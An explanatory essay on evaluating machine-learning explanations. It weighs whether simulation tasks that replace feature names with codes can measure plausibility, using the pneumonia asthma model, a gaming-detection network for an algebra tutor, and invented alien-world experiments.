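# Can simplified human tasks measure the plausibility of an explanation when feature labels are removed?

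## How explanations are tested on people, and what feature labels add

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict something about new cases, such as whether a patient will survive an illness. An explanation of a model uses words, numbers or pictures to help a person understand how the model makes its predictions. To test whether an explanation works, researchers often show it to people and ask them to predict what the model will do. Some of these tests show the model's inputs under their ordinary names, while others replace the names with codes such as v07.

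A model of pneumonia risk shows why feature names might matter. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several models to estimate the probability that a pneumonia patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

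The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose inner workings nobody could read. The researchers decided against using them on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks contained. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, more readable type of model on one of the project's datasets and found the asthma pattern again.

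### Features, labels and explanations

That dataset has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. A feature is an input variable that a model uses, and a feature label is the meaningful name that a reader sees for it. The table below shows four of these features, with made-up patients and codes.

| Feature label | Age | Asthma | Breaths per minute | Temperature (°C) | Outcome: died |
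|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | v03 | v07 | v12 | v15 | |
| Patient A | 48 | no | 22 | 38.1 | no |
| Patient B | 86 | no | 34 | 39.0 | yes |
| Patient C | 71 | yes | 26 | 38.4 | no |

The 2015 model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which means that it adds up separate contributions from single features and from a few pairs of features:

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

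Here xⱼ is the patient's value on feature j, and fⱼ is a curve that converts this value into risk points. The second sum does the same for ten pairs of features, such as age together with cancer. β₀ is a baseline, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total s into a probability of death. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a death rate of one in ten. If all the other terms are zero, the 0.35 points added by an age of 86 raise the predicted probability from that baseline to about 14 per cent. An age of 48 subtracts 0.27 points, which lowers it to about 8 per cent.

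The curves serve as the explanation. A reader can look at all of them to see how the model behaves in general, or at the values for one patient to see what drove one prediction. An explanation of the whole model is usually called global, and an explanation of a single case is called local (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*). A neural network has no such curves, so a second program has to produce the explanation, often as a list of features with a weight for each.

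The arithmetic does not depend on the word "age", so a reader who has the curve for v03 and the value 86 gets the same 14 per cent.

### What a doctor can do with a name

A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" can object because she knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She may also know how hospitals treat patients who have both, which would lead her to the cause of the pattern. If "asthma" is replaced with "v07", she can still check whether v07 lowers the risk score, and by how much, but she can't judge whether that effect is plausible because she doesn't know what v07 stands for.

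Names also let her see where the 2015 model agrees with medical knowledge, since cancer and high levels of urea nitrogen in the blood both raise the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower it, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these terms too. The heart-rate curve led them to a fault in the records. The recorded rate was zero for 91 per cent of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Since most healthy hearts beat within that range, they concluded that whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero. A reader of the coded table would see the same gap but could not tell what it meant.

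Caruana and colleagues did not show doctors the same model with and without feature names, so the comparison with v07 is a thought experiment. It is hard to dispute, though, and there is a similar case in child welfare. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (*The Need for Interpretable Features*, 2022) worked with social workers and social scientists on a model that assigns a risk score from 1 to 20 to reports of possible child abuse. One of these experts noticed that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective".

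Zytek and colleagues distinguish several properties that users need from a feature. A feature is *readable* if its label uses words, or codes that its users already know. "Mother is missing date of birth" is readable, but `x12` and `M_miss_DOB` are not. An *understandable* feature refers to something in the world that users can reason about, and a *meaningful* feature is one that they have reason to connect with the outcome. The missing birth dates were understandable but still puzzled the expert, who saw no reason why they should reduce the danger to a child. The expert could not have noticed this problem if the screen had shown a code.

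Feature labels help some readers more than others. "BUN level", the label for urea nitrogen in the pneumonia data, is routine for a clinician but means little to most other people. Even labels in plain English can be confusing, and the child-welfare staff had trouble with the entry "role of child is sibling is FALSE". How much a test loses by removing the labels therefore depends on who takes the test and how good the labels were.

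### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts methods for evaluating explanations by how close each method comes to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users on realistic tasks. For a diagnostic model, doctors would make diagnoses using the explanations, and researchers would measure whether the diagnoses improved. A shortened version of the task also counts if experts in the field do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the explanations with ones written by humans. They regard good results as strong evidence because the study measures how well the system serves its purpose. Such studies are expensive, and Madsen and colleagues report that researchers who work on language models rarely run them.

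Human-grounded evaluation also uses real people but gives them simplified tasks that, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's words, "maintain the essence of the target application". Studies can often use lay participants, so they can be larger and cheaper. This approach suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they have little time.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as the number of features it mentions, as a stand-in for quality, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly where earlier tests on people have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Feature labels make no difference to such a measure, since the number of features is the same with or without them.

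Human-grounded tests are difficult to design because the simple task must keep the "essence" of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem which factors the simple task must preserve for its results to be informative about the real task. Feature labels may be one of these factors. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a test without them cannot measure plausibility.

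### What participants are asked to do

Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples of human-grounded tasks. All of them can use the pneumonia model.

In a **binary forced choice**, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. *One explanation attributes Patient C's low risk to asthma, the other to a normal breathing rate. Which explanation is better?* The participant's choice is an opinion, so it can't be marked as correct or incorrect.

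In **forward simulation**, participants get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. They might be asked, *"A patient is 86, has no asthma and takes 34 breaths a minute. Going by these curves, will the model rate the risk as high or low?"* The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if it is wrong about the patient. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations include the predicted probability, so participants can just read off the answer. In their own experiments, people studied explanations of one set of cases and then made predictions for another.

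In **counterfactual simulation**, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and say which change to the input would change the output. *The model rates Patient C as low-risk. Which change could move the rating to high: removing the history of asthma, lowering the age to 60, or lowering the temperature to 37 °C?* According to the model's curves, only the first change raises the score. A doctor relying on her own knowledge would be least likely to choose it. With coded features, that option would read "change v07 from yes to no", and a participant could answer the question just as well. Pinto and Paquette asked people questions of this kind about a model that detects when students game a tutoring program. The model's 24 features were labelled v01 to v24, and a typical answer option was "add v07 to action 2".

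Counterfactual simulation also refers to a second procedure, in which researchers edit the input and participants predict the new output. Hase and Bansal used this procedure because it is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to come up with edits. Recent work on language models mostly uses the term in this sense. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as predicting the model's behaviour on a changed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models judged whether a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, allowed them to infer its answer to an altered question.

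### Faithfulness, intelligibility and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The explanation "Asthma lowers the risk" was faithful to the pneumonia model because the model subtracted points for asthma.

Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation. Pinto and Paquette observe that an explanation that helps a researcher modify a model may be useless to a teacher who wants to know, in the middle of a lesson, why a student is struggling.

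Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what a person knows or expects. Any doctor would find the asthma rule implausible. Pinto and Paquette write of agreement with "human intuition". Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model rates a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

Other authors define plausibility differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and remark that the field's vocabulary is not yet standardised, which is still true. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, assesses plausibility by asking whether an explanation "appears coherent and understandable by humans", which covers much of intelligibility. A tidy explanation full of codes might be somewhat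 plausible on Sun's wording, but it is hard to see how it could be plausible at all if the term means agreement with what the reader knows about the subject. Authors also disagree about whether an explanation has to be plausible before anyone can understand it.

### Two terms with a second meaning

"Plausible" means something different in work on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, the model would have rated a patient as low-risk if he had been twenty years younger. Researchers often call a counterfactual plausible when the changed input could occur in real data. The pneumonia dataset covers adults from 18 to 106, so a counterfactual patient aged five would be implausible. A program can check this against the data without asking anyone, and the check works equally well on a column called v03.

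"Feature" and "feature label" have different meanings in research on the internals of language models. A feature there is a unit that researchers extract from the model's internal activity, commonly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,384 such units. A unit that becomes active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might be given a short description such as "mathematics" as its label. Usually another language model writes the description, and there is no reference to check it against. The label "asthma" in a hospital record, by contrast, comes from people who knew what they were recording. A unit inside a language model lacks a label because nobody has yet worked out what it responds to, whereas v07 lacks one because the experimenter has left out a known name.

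## The argument that a task without labels cannot measure plausibility

Pinto and Paquette base their case against label-free tests on a questionnaire they designed about a neural network. The network detects when students are "gaming the system" in Cognitive Tutor Algebra, a program that provides multi-step mathematics problems and hints. Students game the system when they exploit the program to get through the exercises without learning the material, for example by requesting hints until the program shows the answer or by guessing repeatedly until an answer is accepted.

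### The questionnaire

The network learned from the records of 59 students who used the program for a school year. Pinto, Paquette and Bosch report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks For Learner Modeling* that an expert had already reviewed 10,397 clips from these records and found gaming in 708 of them (6.8 per cent). A clip is a short sequence of student actions (five in the questionnaire), each either an answer or a request for a hint.

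Each of the model's 24 features is either present or absent in a given action. Most of them come from an earlier project in which Paquette and two other researchers asked an expert to reason aloud about students' actions. One feature records whether an answer resembles the student's previous answer. Another records whether a student who asks for help is searching for the "bottom-out" hint, the last in the series, which gives the answer away. The questionnaire replaced the features' meaningful names with codes.

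The network detects patterns three actions long. Each pattern is a small template, called a convolutional filter, that the network slides along the clip. The numbers in a template can normally take any value, which makes them hard to read, so the researchers added a penalty of |w² − w| for each number w during training. The penalty is zero only if w is 0 or 1, which makes the finished pattern close to a checklist of features that must be present.

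Participants see the clip as a grid with 24 rows and five columns, in which a blue cell means a feature is present. The patterns appear next to it as green grids with three columns. A background text explains what gaming the system is and what the model is for.

In the forward simulation task, participants say whether the model would identify the clip as gaming and, if so, which pattern matches. In the counterfactual simulation task, they choose from a list the one change that would reverse the model's prediction. They rate their confidence in each answer.

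Pinto and colleagues planned five questions for each task. They would test the questionnaire on graduate students, then recruit participants from a wide range of backgrounds, partly through the mailing list and newsletter of two societies for research on educational data. The main measure was the average share of correct answers. They aimed for 100 participants and expected a margin of error below 10 per cent. They also planned to vary the number of patterns on the screen, to see whether people make more mistakes with more patterns, and to compare participants with and without experience of machine learning.

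### Answering with codes alone

*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) gives the exact matching rule for a later version of the network. A pattern matches if every feature it marks is present in the corresponding action of the clip, whether or not unmarked features are also present. The network identifies a clip as gaming if at least one pattern matches.

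A small invented example with six features and two patterns is enough to try this out. The patterns are:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | v01, v02 | v03 | v03, v04 |
| Pattern 2 | v03 | v03, v04 | v03 |

And these are two clips, with the features that are present in each action:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
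| Clip 1 | v05 | v01, v02 | v03, v06 | v03, v04 | v05 |
| Clip 2 | v01, v02 | v03 | v03 | v05 | v01 |

**Forward simulation.** *Would the model identify Clip 1 as gaming? If so, which pattern matches?*

Pattern 1 must start at an action with both v01 and v02, and only action 2 in Clip 1 has both. Action 3 has the v03 that Pattern 1 requires next, and action 4 has the v03 and v04 it requires after that. All five marked features are present, so the answer is "gaming, Pattern 1". The v06 in action 3 doesn't matter because Pattern 1 does not mark it.

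Pattern 2 almost matches when it starts at action 3. Three of its four marked features are present, but action 5 has v05 where the pattern requires v03. The network divides the number of marked features present by the total number marked, so Pattern 2 scores 3/4, and only a score of 1 counts as a match.

**Counterfactual simulation.** *The model does not identify Clip 2 as gaming. Which change would alter its prediction?*

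- A: add v04 to action 2
- B: add v04 to action 3
- C: remove v03 at action 2
- D: add v02 to action 5

Pattern 1 fits the first three actions of Clip 2 except that action 3 lacks v04, which option B adds. Option A adds v04 to the wrong action, and option D creates the beginning of Pattern 1 at the end of the clip, where too few actions remain to complete it. Option C removes a feature. A careful participant could rule it out without looking at the clip, because the rule only requires features to be present and removing one can never produce a match.

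Neither solution depends on what the codes mean. Someone who had never heard of Cognitive Tutor could get full marks, and so could a short computer program.

### What Pinto and Paquette conclude

In their framework, an explanation is useful only if it is faithful and intelligible, and plausibility is one of the conditions for intelligibility. They take the average share of correct answers as evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility. Participants have to understand the patterns to answer correctly, and that understanding leads to the right answer only if the patterns reflect what the model does.

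Pinto and Paquette then limit this claim. If the model is simple enough, people may succeed at forward or counterfactual simulation "without understanding the purpose, features, or even the domain" of the model. They apply the point to their own questionnaire, which explained gaming in the background text but removed every meaningful name from the patterns. They write that removing the names "makes it impossible to evaluate explanation plausibility". It also weakens the claim that the questionnaire measures intelligibility beyond "a surface-level understanding". They give no reason for leaving the names out.

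Pinto and Paquette mention a further weakness. The questionnaire is not designed for particular users, and its participants have no purpose except to complete it. They say they lacked the exact words for what such a test misses, and they suggest that the framework may need another criterion, something like an explanation's fidelity to its intended context. Restoring the feature names would not solve this problem. A participant could recognise every feature in a pattern and find the pattern sensible, but a teacher might still have no use for it.

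The loss of plausibility matters in practice because, in their view, a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, such as having learned noise in the training data.

The later version of the network gives a good reason to worry about this. It uses 132 patterns with an average of 12 marked features each, while the earlier project with the expert produced 13 patterns with about five each. The network learned none of the expert's patterns, and turning one of its patterns into one of the expert's takes 13.5 cell changes on average. Yet the two sets of patterns detect gaming about equally well in new clips. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the expert's judgements is 0.319 for the network and 0.330 for the expert's patterns. The network may have found signs of gaming that the expert had not described, or some of its patterns may be coincidences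 in the data. Someone has to read the patterns with the feature names on them to decide which.

### A reconstruction of the argument

Pinto and Paquette state their conclusion without deriving it, so the derivation below is a reconstruction. It begins with two models that use the coded patterns from the example above but differ in what the codes stand for.

| Code | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
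| v01 | asks for help | asks for help |
| v02 | is searching for the last hint | takes time to read the hint |
| v03 | wrong answer | correct answer |
| v04 | answer similar to the previous one | first answer on a new step |
| v05 | correct answer | wrong answer |
| v06 | stays in the same part of the problem | stays in the same part of the problem |

Pattern 1 in Model A, which is one of the expert's patterns, describes a student who looks for the hint that gives away the answer, enters a wrong answer, and then enters a similar wrong one. Pattern 1 in Model B describes a student who asks for help, reads the hint, and then answers that step and the next one correctly. Model B would classify this student as gaming the system, which a teacher would find implausible.

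A participant who sees only codes gets the same grids, patterns, questions and answer options for both models. The correct answers are also the same, because they depend on the patterns and not on the names. Nothing in the material could lead participants to answer differently for the two models, so a researcher cannot tell from their answers which model they were tested on.

This can be put in symbols. Let f stand for the coded patterns and d for the dictionary that says what each code means. The researcher makes the test and its answer sheet from f alone. If d₁ is Model A's dictionary and d₂ is Model B's, then for every possible score s

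P(s | f, d₁) = P(s | f, d₂)

Suppose that before the test, a researcher puts the odds at four to one in favour of the sensible model. Bayes' rule revises the odds in light of the evidence by multiplying them by the ratio of these two probabilities. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay at four to one whether participants answer every question correctly or none. A larger sample doesn't help. Confidence ratings, response times and written comments don't help either, since participants produce them in response to the same material.

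Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a general framework in which this result is easy to express. They treat an explanation as an information signal and value it by how much it can improve a specified decision. One of their measures is an upper limit on how well anyone could perform with the explanation. The coded patterns allow perfect performance when the task is to predict the network's output, but they do not raise the limit when the task is to decide whether the model is Model A or Model B.

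The equation compares models that share the same coded patterns, so scores and plausibility could still be correlated across models with different patterns. People probably make fewer mistakes with the expert's patterns, which mark about five features, than with the network's, which mark about twelve. If short patterns also tend to be sensible, sensible models will get higher scores on average. But a researcher could get the same information by counting the marked cells, without recruiting anyone. A short absurd pattern would also score as well as a short sensible one.

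### How much a good score still shows

Participants who score well do understand something about how the model works. To solve the two example questions, they had to understand that the order of actions matters, that a pattern needs all of its marked features, that one matching pattern is enough, and that unmarked features are irrelevant. The participant who ruled out option C had worked out that, in this model, removing a feature can never turn a clip into a case of gaming. Someone looking for an error in the model's code would need to know these facts.

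People could also fail such a test, because twenty-four rows of coloured cells are tiring to compare, especially with many patterns on the screen. If accuracy fell sharply as the number of patterns rose, the researchers would know that the explanation is too complicated for its readers, whatever the features are called.

A label-free score can also reveal explanations that misrepresent the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) describes a forward-simulation experiment in which participants could not use domain knowledge and, after 20 practice trials, predicted an AI's decisions on 20 more. The researchers varied the correctness of the explanations from 100 per cent down to 55 per cent, and participants made worse predictions at 70 and 55 per cent than with fully correct explanations. The researchers call the ability to predict the AI's decisions "a minimal requirement" and note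 that success in such tasks does not necessarily lead to better results when people work with an AI. Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire fits this description well, because an explanation has failed if people can't apply its patterns, but it isn't necessarily plausible if they can.

Restoring the feature labels would not be enough to measure plausibility. A participant who reads that Model B classifies students as gaming the system when they learn from a hint may find this ridiculous and still apply the pattern correctly, because the correct answer is whatever the model outputs. With labels, participants can object to the explanation, but the researcher also has to ask for their objections or design the task so that those objections affect the answers.

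### Clues that survive the removal of names

The reconstruction assumes that the test material is the same for both models. In practice, codes don't always hide what a feature is. In the pneumonia data, a doctor who saw the values 38.1, 39.0 and 38.4 in a column headed v15 would recognise body temperature at once. Whole numbers from 18 to 106 would suggest age. If the table also gave units, she could easily identify most of the medical measurements and judge the plausibility of their effects almost as well as with the names.

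Some label-free tests reveal less than this. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to act as a participant in a user study. The features are called X1 to X5, and the only other information about them is that X1 and X2 are 0 or 1 and the rest are positive quantities. A reader can tell that X3 is a quantity, but not whether it is a blood pressure or a bank balance.

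The gaming features are all present-or-absent, so their values don't reveal what the features mean, but their combinations might. Every action in the data is a request for help, a correct answer or an incorrect answer, and the features that describe hint-seeking occur only when the student asks for help. In the example clips, each action has exactly one of v01, v03 and v05, and v02 appears only with v01. An attentive participant could notice this, and one who knew the research on gaming could also guess which code means "asks for help". Some of the people on the mailing lists that Pinto and colleagues planned to use may well have known that research.

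Even so, this participant couldn't tell Model A from Model B. Both dictionaries fit the regularities, since Model B only swaps correct and wrong answers and gives v02 and v04 meanings that can occur in the same places. Such clues leave fewer dictionaries to consider, but the argument still applies to those that remain. It stops applying only when the clues rule out every sensible reading or every absurd one, as with the temperature column, where v15 could hardly be anything else.

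The regularities also affect which changes are possible. "Add v01 to action 2" would make action 2 of Clip 2 both a request for help and a wrong answer, a combination that never occurs in the data. Most people would see that this makes no sense if the screen showed feature names, but with codes they would first have to notice that v01 and v03 never occur together.

Participants also know from the background text that the model looks for gaming, so they may assume that v01 to v24 stand for suspicious behaviour and that the patterns make sense. They would be as likely to assume this about Model B as about Model A. If a researcher asked them whether the explanation seemed reasonable, their answers would measure their trust in whoever built the model.

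Researchers could find out how much participants can infer from the codes by asking them at the end what they think each code means. Pinto and colleagues planned to ask how participants had approached the tasks, which might reveal some guesses, but their plan does not mention asking what the codes mean.

### The study in Pinto's dissertation

When Pinto and Paquette published their argument in 2024, the questionnaire was part of an ongoing study, and their 2025 paper on the later network still describes the two simulation tasks as future work. Pinto (2025) reported results that December in his doctoral dissertation, *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection*. In a human-grounded evaluation, education researchers used the model's explanations to predict its outputs and to identify how to change those outputs. According to the abstract, they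 did so accurately "regardless of their machine learning expertise". Pinto regards this as strong evidence that the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

The abstract does not give accuracy figures or the number of participants, and it does not state whether the final questionnaire showed feature names or codes. The 2025 paper includes sample explanations with names, among them a short text about a student who asked for help "while searching for a bottom out hint", guessed wrong, and then repeated the attempt without reading the error message. Pinto could have used explanations like this one in the questionnaire or kept the codes from 2024.

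If he kept the codes, the equation above applies to his results. Education researchers would have produced the same scores for a model that penalized students for learning from hints, so "intelligible" would have to mean that the researchers could apply the patterns. That is still worth knowing about a neural network, since most networks provide nothing a person could apply by hand.

If Pinto used feature names, participants could at least have noticed an absurd pattern. High accuracy would still not show that they found the patterns sensible, for the reason given earlier, and Pinto interviewed an expert on gaming to address that question. Names would also make the makeup of the sample more important, because participants would need to know how students behave to judge a named pattern. The abstract compares education researchers with more and less knowledge of machine learning. It reports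 no comparison based on knowledge of student behavior.

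## The case for removing familiar labels

If Pinto's questionnaire showed feature names, his participants could have reached a correct answer in two ways. They could have compared the clip with the patterns, as he intended, or they could have read that a student had searched for the last hint and then entered two similar wrong answers, and concluded from their own knowledge of students that the model would call this gaming. Their answers would not show which method they had used. Other researchers have removed familiar names from their tests to rule out the second method.

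### Answering without the explanation

Here is a forward-simulation question about the pneumonia model, with no explanation attached.

*Two patients have identical records, except that one is 48 and the other is 86. To which of them does the model give the higher risk of death?*

Nearly everyone will correctly pick the 86-year-old without needing the age curve, though the curve also shows the answer. If a researcher showed a hundred people the curve and then asked this question, nearly all of them would answer correctly, even if the curve were too badly drawn to read. If the feature were labeled "v03" instead of "age", they would have to consult the curve or guess.

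Prior knowledge can also lower a score. If the only difference between the patients is that one has asthma, people who rely on general knowledge will pick that patient and be wrong, because the model subtracts points for asthma. When features are named, participants who ignore the explanation will therefore do well on models that match common knowledge and badly on models that don't. This makes prior knowledge a confounder, because both it and the explanation affect the score, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

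A little arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose that a share u of the answers comes from correct use of the explanation, and that the rest come from prior belief or guesswork, which is right with probability g. The expected score is

s = u + (1 − u)g

When codes replace the feature names and each question has two answer options, the chance of answering correctly without the explanation, g, is 0.5. The score is then 50 per cent if nobody uses the explanation and 75 per cent if half of the answers come from it. When the names are shown and the questions are as easy as the one about age, g might be 0.9, and those scores would be 90 and 95 per cent.

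Researchers can estimate g by giving the questions to a control group that sees no explanation. This is a fair reply to the argument, but it requires many participants. With one question per person, detecting the difference between 50 and 75 per cent takes about 55 people per group (at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power), and detecting the difference between 90 and 95 per cent takes about 430. If the two groups score alike, researchers also can't tell whether the explanation was useless or the participants didn't need it.

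Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, raise the further difficulty that people's knowledge and beliefs about a subject may affect how they engage with an explanation, or whether they engage with it at all. A nurse and an accountant could use the same labelled curves quite differently.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) divide the tasks that an explanation can support into intrinsic tasks, which require only the explanation, and extrinsic tasks, which also require facts about the world. Checking whether an output follows from the explanation is intrinsic. Noticing that a system is about to make a mistake is extrinsic, as is the doctor's objection to the asthma rule.

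Narayanan, Doshi-Velez, Kim and their co-authors accept that extrinsic tasks are "ultimately what we care about". But experimenters who use these tasks have to make sure that all participants have similar knowledge and assumptions, and people may come to trust a system more without making better predictions. The team therefore began with an intrinsic task in an invented world. They were also unhappy that researchers often judged their methods by the impression that a result "makes sense to the human reader", and they cite the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues as one example.

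The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out what each of them liked to eat in various circumstances. The explanation was a set of if-then rules, which the researchers had written themselves so that they could control every detail. An invented example in the same style looks like this:

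| If it is ... | the alien wants ... |
|---|---|
| snowing and a weekday | spices |
| snowing and the weekend | grains or fruit |
| raining | dairy |

A dictionary next to the rules lists the foods in each group. For example, a participant might be told that it is snowing on a weekday and the system recommends cumin, then asked whether this agrees with the explanation. It does, because the first rule applies and cumin is a spice. The participant's own taste in winter food doesn't help answer the question. Each question was about a different alien, so tastes could differ between questions.

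A second version had the same logical structure but replaced the circumstances with symptoms and the foods with drugs. The researchers made up the drug names, starting each with the same letter as its type of drug. For example, the antibiotics were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin.

The 2018 study asked only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. A year later almost the same team added two more tasks, which Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In the simulation task, participants chose the food or drug themselves. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a change in the circumstances would affect the verdict on a recommendation. (If it were the weekend, cumin would no longer suit the alien above.)

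Both studies varied the number of rules, from two to ten, and the number of items in each rule's output. They also varied how often the same conditions recurred and how many new concepts the participant had to handle. A concept is a combination of conditions that can have a name. In one 2018 example, an alien that is coughing or checking the news counts as "windy". The rules could contain either the name or the full conditions each time.

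The researchers measured accuracy, response time and how easy participants found the explanations. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in the output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
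| One more concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out, without a name | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. The researchers had expected named concepts to help by shortening the rules, but participants were faster when the rules spelled out every condition. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. Repetition mattered little, and its effect in 2019 was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2019 results on length are inconsistent, since the text reports a significant effect only for recipes, while the regression table shows much stronger evidence for medicines.

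Accuracy changed much less than speed, probably because the instructions put accuracy first. Selecting participants would also have limited changes in accuracy. The 2018 study recruited 600 people and analysed 452, and the 2019 study recruited 900 and analysed 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions, and many were apparently rushing to get paid. The results therefore describe people who could already apply such rules.

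In 2019, participants also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of them wrong. Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire combines similar tasks, so a low score on its counterfactual half might be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to any fault in the patterns.

The recipe and medicine versions gave very similar results. Lage and colleagues counted 21 cases in which a factor had a significant effect in at least one version. In 19 of these, the effect clearly went in the same direction in both versions, and in the other two the medicine version was inconclusive. They take this as a sign that some principles for designing explanations hold across subjects. If so, a fictional test could stand in for a real one. But both subjects were fictional, and no rule in either could contradict anything the participants knew. A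 doctor who reads the asthma rule may stop to reread it, and an experiment with aliens can't measure how long that takes.

### The Alien Zoo

The participants in these studies could see the rules. Kuhl and colleagues built a web game to test whether explanations help people discover rules they have never seen.

The player looks after a pack of small aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, the player decides how many leaves, from none to six, to feed them from each of five plants. The plants have no names and are shown as the same leaf in five colours. A model then predicts how the meal affects the pack, which grows or shrinks accordingly. Players start with 20 shubs, and the pack can't fall below two. The five best players in each experiment earned an extra dollar.

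In the first experiment, the pack did better the more leaves of plant 2 it got, up to five, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference. Because of the five-leaf limit, players couldn't succeed by simply choosing the maximum. About 9 per cent of the 16,807 possible meals satisfy these conditions. The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5, which raised the share to about 20 per cent.

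After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two meals and the results. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a counterfactual explanation for each meal, which showed a different choice of leaves that would have led to a better result. The other half were the control group.

Each experiment had 45 participants, of whom 39 in the first and 43 in the second remained after checks for inattention. In the first experiment, players who received explanations had significantly larger packs from round 9 onwards, while no player in the control group had got above the minimum of two shubs by the end. In the easier second experiment, some control players improved, but the group with explanations was ahead from round 5.

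A questionnaire after the game asked which plants had mattered. In the first experiment, players with explanations were better at identifying both the relevant and the irrelevant plants. In the second, the two groups scored similarly overall, although everyone in the explanation group recognised that plant 2 mattered and only 57 per cent of the control group did. Players with explanations also found their feedback more helpful, but they didn't make decisions faster.

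The alien setting makes these results easy to interpret because, as Kuhl and colleagues write, "any user is a novice when it comes to feeding aliens". If the game had been about rabbits, players would already have had beliefs about what rabbits eat, and some of the control group might have fed their animals well from the first round. The control group's failure with shubs confirms that players had no useful prior knowledge, so the other group's success must come from the explanations.

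People can still form expectations in an invented setting. Kuhl and colleagues can't rule out that some players settled on a wrong theory early and then looked only for evidence to support it. They also leave open whether the results apply to other tasks, subjects and users. All five features in the game are leaf counts, and people may find other types of feature easier or harder to reason about.

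The group had already used the zoo to compare two kinds of counterfactual explanation in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). One kind stayed as close as possible to the player's own meal. The other was restricted to meals that were "plausible" in the second sense, meaning that they resembled the training data. Players learned better from the first kind. A label-free game can test the value of plausibility in this sense because a meal's resemblance to the training data doesn't depend on what the player knows about shubs.

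### Codes and fictional names

Bare codes and fictional names both keep prior knowledge out of a test, but they differ in what Zytek and colleagues call readable, understandable and meaningful features. A code such as v07 is not readable. "Weekend" is readable, and it is understandable because it refers to something people can reason about. It is not meaningful in the alien world, since nobody has a reason to connect weekends with an alien's appetite for fruit. The coloured leaves in the zoo fall between the two. Players can picture them and tell them apart, but can't infer anything about nutrition from their colours.

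People who score low on a test with 24 codes may have misunderstood the patterns, or they may have lost track of whether they were looking at v13 or v18. They are less likely to confuse "snowing" with "weekend", so a fictional story is better for testing how many rules a person can handle. But familiar words can carry some of their usual associations, so a participant in the alien clinic might well feel that a sore throat calls for an antibiotic.

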